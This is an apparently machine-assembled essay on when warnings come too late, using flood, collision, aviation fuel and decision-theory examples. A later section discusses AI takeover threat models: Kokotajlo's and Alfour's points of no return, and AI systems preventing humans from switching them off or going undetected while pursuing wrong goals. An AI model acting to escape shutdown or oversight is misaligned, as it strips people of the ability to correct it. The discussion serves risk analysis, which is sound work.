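# When a Warning Comes Too Late to Act On, and How to Recognise the Point of No Return

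## What a warning needs before anyone can act on it

A warning is a message that harm may be coming. Governments and scientists issue warnings about floods, wars, famines and asteroids, and the usual advice is to issue them early. Many still come late, after the river has overflowed or the fighting has started. A late warning may save many people or make no difference to anyone. What determines whether it helps? And could someone have recognised, before it passed, the last moment when a warning would have been enough to stop the harm?

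Whether a warning comes too late depends on the action it is meant to allow. In an invented example, a town learns that a flood will arrive in six hours. Raising the flood wall takes two days, moving all the hospital's patients takes eight hours, clearing the low streets takes three hours, and carrying valuables upstairs takes twenty minutes. The warning is too late to raise the wall or move all the patients, but it leaves enough time to clear the streets. If it came only half an hour before the flood, there would be time only to move the valuables. The options run out one at a time, and some may remain long after it is too late to prevent the flood.

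### Lead time, response time and options

Lead time is the time between the receipt of a warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time someone needs to decide on a protective act and complete it. An act is an option only while someone can still complete it in time to affect the outcome, which requires the lead time to exceed the response time. As the harm gets closer, the slowest acts stop being options first.

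Some actions help even if they are only partly completed. If a town has evacuated half its low-lying streets when the flood arrives, the people from those streets are already out. The simplest way to handle this is to treat each street's evacuation as a separate action with its own response time.

Astronomers who look for objects on course to hit the Earth already use a version of the test. *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning* (2011) counts lead time from when astronomers first determine the object's orbit, and sets a minimum based on how much people on the ground would have to do. The minimum is 30 days for the larger objects considered and about a week for one the size of the Tunguska impactor, which flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. The paper then rates a survey by its "blind time", which is how long the survey must run before half the impactors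 of a given size would be found with more than the minimum lead time. By this measure, spotting a Tunguska-sized object three days before impact doesn't count as enough warning. But the minimum depends on the response, and three days is long enough to tell people to stay away from windows.

The same comparison is easy to get wrong when the times are in seconds. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes a system that warns drivers of an impending crash. In tests, the warning came 2.8 seconds ahead on average, and at least 1.8 seconds ahead in 95% of dangerous situations. The paper compares the 1.8 seconds with an average driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds and concludes that there is enough margin for safe braking. But reaction time is only part of response time, which also includes the time needed to stop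 the car.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a car heading for a stationary obstacle, count the warning time as the time to impact at unchanged speed, and let the driver brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared. After a 1.8-second warning and a 1.5-second reaction, 0.3 seconds remain, and the car can stop short of the obstacle only if it was doing less than about 17 km/h. From 60 km/h it still hits, at about 51 km/h. With the average warning of 2.8 seconds the same driver can stop from about 75 km/h. So for a good many drivers the shorter warning is too late to prevent the crash and in time to make it a bit less violent. (And plenty of drivers are slower than average.)

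### Where the response time goes

A driver responds alone, but a response in a town or a ministry involves several people, so it helps to split the response time into detecting, deciding, communicating and acting. In the flood example, a river gauge sends its reading to the town office at two o'clock, six hours before the water arrives. The duty officer notices it after forty minutes, the mayor takes another fifty to decide, the alert takes thirty to reach the households, and the households need three hours to walk out of the low streets. The total is five hours, and the evacuation itself takes only three of them. If the mayor spends an extra hour and a half waiting for a second reading, the total rises to six and a half hours, and it is too late to complete the evacuation even though nobody decided against it.

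Lead time also depends on who is receiving the warning. The town office had six hours, but households had four. A warning service can accurately report six hours, but someone with a sick parent upstairs needs to know they have four.

The response time is not fixed either. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews warnings of climate tipping points, which are levels of pressure beyond which a system moves by itself towards a different state. It links the lead time of a prediction to the options available. Drawing on earlier work by Biesbroek and others, it adds that the window for acting depends on the human system as well as the natural one, so somebody has to track political will, money and the readiness of institutions along with the ice and the ocean. Decisions made today can also rule out later options. A town that builds houses across its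 only evacuation road lengthens its response time for every future flood, a change that river gauges don't measure.

One way to shorten the response is to take the decision beforehand. Cova, Dennison and colleagues (2017), in *Warning Triggers in Environmental Hazards*, study rules under which a preset condition in the environment leads emergency managers to recommend a specified protective action to a specified group. Such a rule settles in advance who should act, what they should do and when they should start. A wildfire crossing a particular ridge, for example, can be the signal to evacuate the community below it. The workplace-safety publication OHS Insider lists four tests that a trigger of this kind should pass:

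- people can readily detect the condition;
- the group is well defined, can receive the warning and is willing to act on it;
- there is a feasible action that really does protect;
- the warning can get out in time.

Only the last of these requirements is about time. A warning can come with hours to spare and still fail because nobody knows what to do, or because the people who hear it don't believe it.

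Even a warning that leaves enough time may be too vague about when the harm will come. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (2021), which studies abrupt changes in the winds high in the atmosphere, argues that a forecast should come some time before the impact and be precise enough for people to time their response. The paper distinguishes the committor, which is the probability that the system will reach the new state before it returns to the old one, from the expected time until it gets there. A higher probability generally means a shorter wait, but the atmosphere can be nearly certain to change and still take a long time to do so. The paper therefore recommends using both quantities to decide when to raise the alarm. The distinction also matters outside the stratosphere, because people may have plenty of time to prepare for an outcome they can no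 longer prevent.

There is one more requirement, which has nothing to do with time. The message has to be capable of changing what somebody does. Du Plessis and colleagues give the limiting case of an act that costs nothing and brings a benefit if the system tips. People should simply do it, and a warning would be superfluous. Warnings matter when acting is expensive and the harm is uncertain, so that it would be a mistake to act every time and a mistake never to act. An actionable warning, then, is one that can change which available act is best, while someone can still complete that act. (Decision theorists call the expected gain from choosing after a message rather than before it the value of information.)

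### Early and late in conflict warning

People who work on preventing wars use "early" and "late" in a narrower sense. Dorn (2004), in *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General of Threats to Peace*, examines the Secretary-General's power to bring such threats before the Security Council. He defines early warning as alerting a recognised authority to a new or renewed threat soon enough for that authority to attempt preventive action. A warning is late if it leaves too little time for such an attempt. He suggests that the word "warning" may not apply at all if the conflict is already escalating rapidly.

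Dorn measures a warning by how far ahead it comes, how strong it is and how accurate it is. These trade off against each other, so he doesn't conclude that earlier is always better. Predictions get worse over longer ranges, and states are unlikely to respond to a warning that doesn't convince them. He thinks one to six months' notice is about right for most conflicts, although he allows that strategic warnings can come years ahead.

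His definition of "early" is more generous than the basic test in one way, because it requires only enough time to *attempt* prevention. If a negotiation needs three months, a warning that gives diplomats three weeks would still count as early, since they could start, even though it arrived too late for them to reach a settlement.

These definitions measure lateness only by whether a conflict can still be prevented. This suits Dorn's purpose, because his subject is stopping conflicts before they begin, and he deliberately sets aside the many times a Secretary-General warned that a war already under discussion might get worse. But those were also warnings about a harm still to come. Whether a warning is late depends on which harm it concerns and what action it is meant to prompt. A message that fighting has broken out in the capital comes too late to prevent that fighting, but it may be an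 early warning for a city two hundred kilometres away.

Dorn argues in his chapter that even if an early warning gets no response and the conflict escalates, information gathered early should make the Secretary-General and his staff more effective in managing the crisis and building peace afterwards. He also classes the Secretary-General's alert over the Congo in 1960 as late, though the Security Council responded by sending a peacekeeping force. It is therefore better to use "late warning" for a message that arrives when there is no longer time to attempt prevention, whether or not other options remain.

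### The fuel calculation

The term "point of no return" comes from air navigation, where a crew can calculate it. SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an article in an aviation-safety reference, defines it as the point in a flight at which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. In general use, it is the last moment at which a given actor, with given means, can still prevent a given outcome. In the flight example, that outcome is having to land somewhere other than the departure airfield.

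Let E be the hours of fuel at take-off, O the ground speed on the way out and H the ground speed on the way home, and assume that the engines burn fuel at the same rate in both directions. After T hours the aircraft is O × T kilometres from home. It has E − T hours of fuel left, which will carry it H × (E − T) kilometres back. At the last moment to turn round, those two distances are equal:

O × T = H × (E − T), so T = E × H / (O + H).

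*Point of No Return (PNR)* (2009), a post on an aviation blog, gives the same formula. In it, the pilot James Albright quotes the version that gives distance, E × H × O / (O + H), from the handbook of a Gulfstream G450 business jet. Dividing that distance by the outbound speed gives the time.

Suppose an aircraft has 10 hours of fuel and flies out at 400 km/h and home at 500 km/h. The last moment to turn back is 10 × 500 / (400 + 500) = 5.56 hours after departure, when the aircraft is about 2,220 km out. If the speed home falls to 300 km/h, perhaps because of a strong headwind, the last moment comes earlier, at 10 × 300 / (400 + 300) = 4.29 hours.

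Suppose the crew learns of the change at hour 5. By the old figures, they had more than half an hour left before the point of no return. By the new ones, they passed it about 43 minutes ago, and they may not have noticed anything different in the cockpit when they did. They are 2,000 km from home, which is 6 hours 40 minutes of flying at 300 km/h, and they have only 5 hours of fuel, so they cannot return. But they can comfortably reach another airfield two and a half hours away, so the message still came in time for them to land safely.

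The same basic test applies here. The harm is running out of fuel at hour 10, so the lead time at hour 5 is 5 hours, and each possible landing has its own response time. The aircraft adds a complication that the flood didn't have, because it is flying away from the place it may need to land. Each hour outbound takes an hour off the time left and adds 48 minutes to the flight home at the original return speed, or 80 minutes at the lower one. Anyone who watched only the fuel gauge would therefore overestimate how long they had to act.

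Pilots plan to return with fuel left in the tanks. ANAC's *point of no return*, an entry in the glossary of Brazil's civil aviation agency, includes a given safety margin of fuel for the return, and Albright prefers the name "point of safe return" for a calculation that includes fuel for holding, landing and diverting. If the crew in the example keeps an hour of fuel in reserve, the original turning point moves from 5.56 hours to exactly 5. For a short time after passing the safe point, a crew can still get back by using its reserve. ANAC's *PNR (1)*, a companion entry, notes that the planned figure leaves out changes in fuel consumption after departure, so the crew must calculate it again in flight.

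Passing the point of no return often matters very little. Barry Schiff, writing in AOPA's *Point of no return* (2021), a column for American aircraft owners and pilots, thinks the point has no practical meaning in civil aviation, because an airliner that reaches it is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure airport. He considers the equal time point, where going on takes as long as going back, more useful. If the destination in the example is 3,600 km away, the equal time point at the original speeds comes at hour 5. At 5.56 hours, when turning back stops being possible, the crew needs about 3.4 hours to go on and 4.4 to go back, so they would probably not have turned back anyway.

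Schiff allows an exception for bad weather ahead, which is the main concern on some flights, such as those to a remote island where there may be nowhere else to land. For an isolated airfield, SKYbrary's *Alternate Aerodrome* requires the crew to determine the point of no return and not to pass it unless an assessment of the weather, traffic and other conditions shows that they can land safely on arrival. If a report of fog on the island reaches the crew ten minutes before that point, they can still turn back, but the same report may be useless ten minutes after it. Over a continent with many airfields, that twenty-minute difference would hardly matter.

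The crew that hears about the headwind at hour 5 faces two separate questions. The first is how useful the warning still is. That depends on which airfields are still in reach and where the crew would have gone without the warning. It doesn't matter that the point of no return passed at 4.29 hours rather than 4.9. The second question is whether they could have recognised the point in time, which would have required a forecast of the speed home while they were still close enough to use it. The answers are independent, because a crew could know exactly when the point passed and have nowhere left to land, or miss it completely and still choose the right airfield. The aircraft is an easy case, since the crew has a fuel gauge, a known speed and a one-line formula.

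## What a late warning is worth in decision theory

The flight crew who heard about the headwind at hour 5 could no longer get home, but the message still helped them choose where to land. Decision theorists measure this help as the value of information, which is the best result someone can expect if they hear the message before choosing, minus the best they can expect if they choose without it.

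*The Value of Information in War*, an article that credits the Stanford professor Ronald Howard with inventing the theory in 1966, uses the example of an umbrella. The chance of heavy rain is 10%, and rain would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Someone who must choose without a forecast should buy one. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. (The idea is a little older than 1966. As Torsell (2024) notes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Raiffa and Schlaifer had treated the value of sampling information in a book of 1961.)

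The same forecast is worth nothing to someone already carrying an umbrella, who will stay dry either way, or to someone already out on the street with no umbrella and no shop nearby. Information has no value when the same act is best whichever message arrives. This is always the case when only one act is left, so even a perfectly accurate warning is worthless if it comes that late.

### A storm and a shrinking list of options

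Suppose a storm has a 0.2 chance of hitting a town, which will lose 100 units if the storm hits and nobody has acted. Evacuating means losing 10 units whether or not the storm hits, but it prevents any further loss. Sheltering means losing 2 units, plus another 50 if the storm hits. These invented figures measure everything the town cares about, including lives, on a single scale. The town wants the lowest expected loss.

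Without a forecast, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, sheltering 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, and evacuating 10, so the town should evacuate because that has the lowest expected cost. With a perfect forecast, it would evacuate only if the storm was coming, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The forecast is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8.

Once there is no time left to evacuate, the town should shelter if it has no forecast, at an expected cost of 12. With a perfect forecast it would shelter only if the storm was coming, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, so the forecast is worth 1.6. Once it is also too late to shelter, the expected cost is 20 with or without the forecast.

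| Acts still open | Expected cost without a forecast | Expected cost with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate, shelter or do nothing | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Shelter or do nothing | 12 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is correct only if the list of acts leaves out nothing useful. Suppose the town could still call rescue crews to its edge, at a cost of 1, and that this would cut the loss from 100 to 90. Calling them without a forecast has an expected cost of 19. Calling them only if the storm is coming has an expected cost of 0.2 × 91 = 18.2, so the forecast is worth 0.8. Calling a warning worthless therefore requires checking first that the list omits no act like this one.

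Real forecasts make mistakes, and these can make a forecast lose its value sooner. A forecast that catches 90% of storms and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without a storm is worth 5.4 while all the options are open and 0.48 once evacuation has closed. A weaker forecast, which catches 60% of storms and raises a false alarm in 20% of cases without one, is worth 1.76 at first and nothing once evacuation has closed. Sheltering is still possible then and would still halve the loss, and it beats doing nothing as long as the chance of a storm is above 4%. When the weaker forecast raises no alarm, the chance is still about 11%, so the town should shelter either way and the forecast can't help it decide.

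### Why the value can rise after an option closes

A forecast can gain value as time runs out, although in the table it loses value at each step. Suppose the town has a barrier across the harbour mouth, which costs 3 to close and also prevents all the loss, but takes longer than the evacuation. While there is still time to close the barrier, the town's best choice without a forecast is to close it, at a cost of 3. A perfect forecast would cut the expected cost to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it is worth 2.4. Once it is too late to close the barrier, the town is back in the first row of the table and the forecast is worth 8.

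The town is worse off, since its expected cost has risen from 3 to 10 without a forecast and from 0.6 to 2 with one. But the forecast is worth more, because its value is the difference between those two costs, which has grown from 2.4 to 8. The precaution used to be so cheap that it hardly mattered whether the town knew a storm was coming. Now the town has to choose between an expensive precaution and a large risk, so knowing matters a good deal.

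A rise in the value of a warning therefore doesn't mean that things are going well, and the prospect of more valuable information later is not a good reason to delay a cheap precaution. The loss from an option closing is the resulting increase in expected cost. Losing the barrier raises the town's expected cost by 7 if no forecast is coming and by 1.4 if a perfect one is.

### Good's theorem

None of the forecasts so far had negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal chooser's decision. Torsell traces earlier versions of the result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

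The proof is short. Suppose that one of two messages, E1 or E2, will arrive, with probabilities P(E1) and P(E2), and let U(A, E) be the expected utility of act A if message E is the one that arrives. Someone who chooses before the message has to pick a single act for both cases, and can expect at best

max over A of [P(E1) × U(A, E1) + P(E2) × U(A, E2)].

Someone who chooses afterwards can pick a different act for each message, and can expect

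P(E1) × [max over A of U(A, E1)] + P(E2) × [max over A of U(A, E2)].

The second amount can't be smaller, because a person who hears the message can still do what they would have done without it. It is larger unless the same act is best for both messages. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes in *Don't Look Now*. If a government can pick the best tax regime for each American state separately, the total can't be worse than under the best single regime for the whole country.

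This is a claim about expectations. A forecast can still mislead people on the day, and a town that acts on a false "all clear" may do worse than one that heard nothing. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- the chooser maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities;
- they will revise those probabilities correctly when the message arrives, and know that they will;
- getting the message doesn't affect the events that decide how well each act turns out;
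- the message is free.

For warnings, the assumption that probabilities are precise matters more than the assumption that the message is certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain information. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. Officials who can only put the chance of a storm somewhere between 10% and 30% have imprecise beliefs of this kind.

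Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simpler exception. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, and someone offers to reveal the villain before she chooses. She should refuse, since knowing would spoil the novel. His other three counterexamples involve somebody who has predicted how the chooser will behave and arranged the payoffs to match, which an enemy general might do but a storm can't.

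Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of the three are even. If it is at 52, two of the three are odd. So a glance always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Suppose the person is offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents for a $1 prize. If they don't look, they should take neither. If they do look, they will pay 60 cents for the losing bet.

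The example assumes that people cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received, which Ahmed and Salow admit is open to dispute. It also needs a question on which small errors always mislead, and whether a storm will hit is not usually such a question. They would replace the advice to look before you leap with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational when it lets you do that.

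For late warnings, the theorem's most important assumption is that the message is free. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that getting the message uses up no money, time or opportunity, so the theorem doesn't recommend waiting for a message if an option will close in the meantime. In the storm example, suppose the perfect forecast will arrive just after the last moment for evacuation. The town loses 10 if it evacuates now, and an expected 10.4 if it waits for the forecast and shelters only when the storm is coming. It should therefore evacuate now, even though the forecast will be free to read. The same forecast is worth 1.6 to a town that has already missed the evacuation.

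### Checking a decision that is already under way

Many late messages reach people who have already begun to act and must choose whether to continue or stop. That choice depends only on the costs and losses still to come, because neither option recovers what they have already spent.

Suppose the town has spent 4 of the 10 units its evacuation costs. Finishing costs another 6 and prevents all the loss. Without a forecast, the town should finish, because stopping has an expected cost of at least 12. With a perfect forecast, it would finish if the storm was coming and stop if it wasn't. It would have a 0.8 chance of stopping and saving 6, so the forecast is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If the town has already spent 9 units, only 1 is left to save, and the forecast is worth 0.8.

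These figures assume that stopping is free, but turning the buses round and reopening the hospital may cost something. Let R be the cost of finishing and S the cost of stopping. The check is then worth 0.8 × (R − S) if R is larger than S, and nothing otherwise. With S = 2, it is worth 3.2 when the town has spent 4 units. When the town has spent 9, stopping costs more than finishing, so the town should carry on even if it learns that no storm is coming, and the check has no value for this decision.

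A check can still be valuable when there is little left to spend, though, if the last step is dangerous. In the example so far, a mistaken evacuation wastes only money, but continuing can also do harm. Suppose the last stage costs 1 unit and sends a convoy along a coast road. There is a 0.05 chance that the road has flooded, in which case the convoy will suffer a loss of 60. Without a report on the road, continuing has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4, which is still much better than stopping to shelter at 12. If a report reveals that the road has flooded, the town can switch to sheltering, at an expected cost of 12 instead of 61. The report is therefore worth 0.05 × 49 = 2.45, more than twice what the town has left to spend.

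All of this assumes that the people in charge would stop if warned. If they would continue whatever they were told, as people often do in experiments and when flying, the check is worth nothing to them because it can't change what they do, just as a forecast is worth nothing when only one option is left.

### When to wait

A town that hasn't yet acted can also wait for a better forecast. Economists worked out much of the theory of waiting in the 1970s by thinking about forests and wild land.

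*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examine irreversible development. One of Henry's examples is a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often simplify such decisions by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average and then picking the option with the highest net benefit. Henry proved that planners who do this choose irreversible options too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

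Suppose a road through a forest is worth 60 if built now and 55 if built a year from now. The forest, if left alone, will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds, and a survey will settle which within a year. On average the forest is worth 50, which is less than 60, so a planner using the shortcut would build now. But a planner who waits for the survey can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build the road if it is worth nothing. That comes to 77.5 on average, 17.5 more than building now.

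The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so without the survey, waiting would only lose 5.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they relate. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the forest is left standing for now. In the example it is 22.5, measured against the 55 a planner would get by waiting, learning nothing and building late. The other measure, developed by Dixit and Pindyck for investment, is the net gain from waiting, which is 17.5. The difference of 5 is the loss from delay. A large quasi-option value therefore isn't enough to justify waiting, because the loss from delay might be larger.

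People seem to respond to the prospect of learning. Henry's result implies that someone who expects more information before their later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their subjects' choices strongly supported this prediction.

The same reasoning that favours delaying a road in the forest case can favour a quick evacuation in a storm, because each keeps a choice open. If the planner waits, the forest will still be there at the end of the year, but a mayor who waits until the end of the storm will no longer be able to evacuate.

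Sometimes the mayor can pay for extra time. Suppose the forecast will arrive too late for an ordinary evacuation, but keeping buses and drivers on standby would shorten the evacuation enough to start it after the forecast arrives. If the forecast will be perfect, standby is worth up to 8, the value of the forecast with every option open. For the forecast that catches 90% of storms, it is worth up to 5.4, and for the weaker one, up to 1.76. If no forecast is coming, standby is worth nothing, because the town will know no more tomorrow than it does today and may as well evacuate now.

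The prospect of information can raise or lower the value of keeping an option open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect Henry described holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. That condition fails for the harbour barrier, because the forecast is worth less to the town when the barrier is available. The town would pay up to 7 to keep the barrier available if no forecast was coming, but only 1.4 if a perfect one was. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the standard conclusions need changing when developers can build on part of the land rather than all or none of it.

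### A worse forecast that comes sooner

Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run predictions when people can adjust their decisions as new information arrives. For the town, the answer depends on whether the short-run forecast arrives while residents can still evacuate.

Suppose the forecast that catches 90% of storms will arrive in six hours, evacuation will be possible for only twelve, and a perfect forecast will arrive in eighteen, when people can still shelter. Evacuating now costs 10. Waiting for the perfect forecast has an expected cost of 10.4. If the town waits for the first forecast, evacuates if there is an alarm and otherwise does nothing, its expected cost is 4.6. The less accurate forecast is far more useful because it arrives while the town can still evacuate.

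The late, perfect forecast still helps if the town uses it alongside the early one. When the early forecast misses a storm, the late one gives people a chance to shelter, which reduces the expected loss from 4.6 to 3.64. The late warning is therefore worth 0.96 as a backup, even though it arrives too late for the best option.

Hurricane planners face the same trade-off. They usually treat preparation as a single choice based on the current chance of a strike. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, point out that this leaves out the value of waiting for updated forecasts. They instead model preparation as a series of decisions by someone who knows that forecasts will improve as the storm gets closer.

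Acting early leads to many false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* uses a model of storm movement based on past Atlantic tracks. It finds that officials who will accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. These rates result from typical evacuation times and the uncertainty of storm tracks, so a false alarm doesn't by itself show that officials chose badly.

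Officials can do better by evacuating faster. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth*, examined US National Hurricane Center forecasts from the 2014–2018 seasons. She found that in some regions where officials must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in the lead time they need could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A second road out of town has some of the same value as a better forecast, because it lets officials wait for later forecasts and still get everyone out.

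Waiting doesn't help, however, when the only way to learn is to act. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the case where a decision-maker can get new information only by making an irreversible commitment. War may be partly like this. *The Value of Information in War* quotes the political scientist Hein Goemans, who holds that people learn things on the battlefield that they can't learn any other way. If he is right, a government that delays a war to find out how it would go may learn very little. That removes one reason for delay, though it doesn't make the war worth starting.

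### This crisis and the next one

A message that arrives too late for one decision may be in time for another. Suppose a report reaches the town after sheltering has closed, so it is worth nothing for this storm, but it shows whether the town lies on a common storm track or a rare one. Before the report, the two were equally likely. The next storm will hit with probability 0.38 on a common track and 0.02 on a rare one. The average is 0.2, so without the report the town would evacuate next time at a cost of 10. With it, the town would evacuate if it lies on the common track, at a cost of 10, and otherwise do nothing, at an expected cost of 2. That averages 6, so the report is worth 4 for the next storm.

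Adding the two figures and calling the report a warning worth 4 would be misleading, because the report did nothing for the people in the path of the first storm. The 4 is the report's value for a different decision, with its own options and lead time, and the town will gain that value only if somebody keeps the report and uses it.

The report may also go out of date. *Information Perishing and Replenishment* (Grum, 1977), a Stanford thesis that Howard supervised, starts from one of Howard's examples, in which perfect information about a bidder's own costs is worth 1/96 of a unit. Grum points out that the figure holds only if the information is both "timely" and "fresh". The bidder can't use it if it arrives after the bid, and if it arrives long before, his costs may have changed by the time he bids.

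Grum calls this second kind of loss perishing and argues that it is inevitable. In his first example, someone guesses which of two states a system is in, winning 100 if right and losing 100 if wrong. At each step the system moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.9, and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.8. With no report, the best guess is state 2, which wins 5.88 on average. On these figures, a perfect report of the current state is worth about 94 if the guess comes at once, 64 one step later and 43 after two steps. From the ninth step on it is worth nothing, because state 2 is the better guess whatever the old report was. A town that records the lessons of one storm has the same problem if the coastline, the roads or the people have changed by the next.

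## What a point of no return depends on

The storm examples assumed that the town knew when each option would close. In practice somebody has to work that out, and it is easy to pick the wrong date. People who try to reduce the risk that AI systems will take control of the world often want to know when that might happen before they choose a career. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that they should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years before any AI controls anything.

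He describes three ways this could happen. A laboratory might have a superhuman system, still confined, while nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals are about to release their own. Weaker systems might be making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI tools for persuasion might have made public debate so partisan that no government will take the risk seriously. In that last case, people could get plenty of warnings but would have lost the ability to respond to them.

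Suppose the takeover is 15 years away, and someone plans five years of study followed by work that needs another five years to have any effect. Her work would take effect five years before the takeover, but two years too late if governments stop listening in eight years. Kokotajlo later added that a career choice should allow for nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end a person's influence sooner.

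### Nets of different strength

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that people have to act before the harm occurs, but objected that the post treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The commenter gave the example of a falling 1 kg ball. We can't say when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground unless we know what would be used to stop it. If it's a net, the answer depends on how fast a ball the net can hold.

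Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from 30 metres gains 9.8 m/s every second and lands after about 2.5 seconds, at about 24 m/s. A net that can hold it at up to 10 m/s has to catch it within about one second, and a net that can hold it at up to 20 m/s within about two. A net rated for 30 m/s can catch it all the way down. The point of no return depends on the strength of the net, so nobody can work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

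Kokotajlo agreed, but pointed out that his post already defined the point relative to a "we", meaning a group of people who could lose much of their present influence. The definition given with the aircraft example specifies the actor and the means for the same reason.

The commenter also objected that influence over something as complicated as AI may fade without any identifiable date, and naming the means doesn't answer that objection. On this view, anyone pessimistic about AI should think that most of the chance to prevent disaster is already gone, some of it lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo's post mentions gradual loss, but the commenter thought the loss was really gradual and a single date was at best an approximation.

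Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against whatever influence a group has now. Even if the group had far more five years ago, it reaches its point of no return when it loses most of what is left. This suits someone deciding what to do next, because past losses shouldn't affect that decision, just as money already spent on an evacuation shouldn't affect whether to finish it. But an inquiry into who acted too late has to measure from some earlier date, because by this definition a group that had wasted 99% of its influence would still have its point of no return ahead of it.

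If influence does fade gradually, an act may remain possible long after it has stopped being worth doing. Suppose a campaign would bring a benefit of 100 if it succeeded. It has a 50% chance of success if it starts today, and that chance falls by a fifth with each year of delay, to about 20% after four years and 5% after ten, without ever reaching zero. If the campaign costs 20, it is worth starting for about the next four years, and if it costs 5, for about the next ten, though no event marks the end of either period.

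Early delay also does the most damage in this example. The first year of waiting lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the fifth lowers it by about 4. Someone who resolved to act "before the point of no return" and started in year four would have kept the resolution but lost more than half of the original chance.

### Hard and soft points

Political will is one of the means an actor may lack, and it can disappear while the technical means remain. Alfour (2025), in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, distinguishes two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships depend on them. He thinks that the soft point will probably come first and that it is about as hard to reverse.

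One commenter brought up GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying users because the public liked it. This shows that users' attachment can change a company's decision about one product, but not that a government couldn't switch off a dangerous system. The commenter preferred a different test, under which the point of no return comes when even the people in power can no longer find out that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goals, or can no longer do anything about it.

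In a longer essay, Alfour defines the soft point as the stage at which too little geopolitical will remains to turn the systems off. Another commenter objected that this will can return. A head of state might decide that AI development had to stop, or mass unemployment might bring parties that oppose AI to power. If the will to act can return, it is unclear in what sense the soft point is a point of no return.

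Alfour conceded that he had written this badly. He meant a stage at which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains, rather than a period in which nobody happens to want regulation. This answers the objection, but it makes the soft point very hard to recognise, because a government that has lost the capacity to act may behave exactly like one that is not interested this year.

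A lack of will is final only if it outlasts the chance to act effectively. If that chance ends in four years and the will to act would take six to return, the lack of will is as final as a broken switch. If the will would return in two, people will have lost two years but can still act. The objector seemed to see this difficulty, remarking that four years "is like infinity these days" for a democracy waiting on an election. Warnings may also help restore the will to act, so people who stop issuing them because they decide that a soft point has passed may remove one of the things that could have reversed it.

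### Staying safe and getting back to safety

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has a more exact version of these ideas. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes viability theory, a branch of control theory developed by Aubin and his collaborators.

The state of a system is a list of numbers, x, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The state changes at a rate that depends on x and on a control, u, such as how hard the driver brakes:

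dx/dt = f(x, u).

Somebody then marks some states as desirable. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting states from which at least one choice of controls over time keeps the system in desirable states forever. The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which at least one choice of controls reaches the target in finite time.

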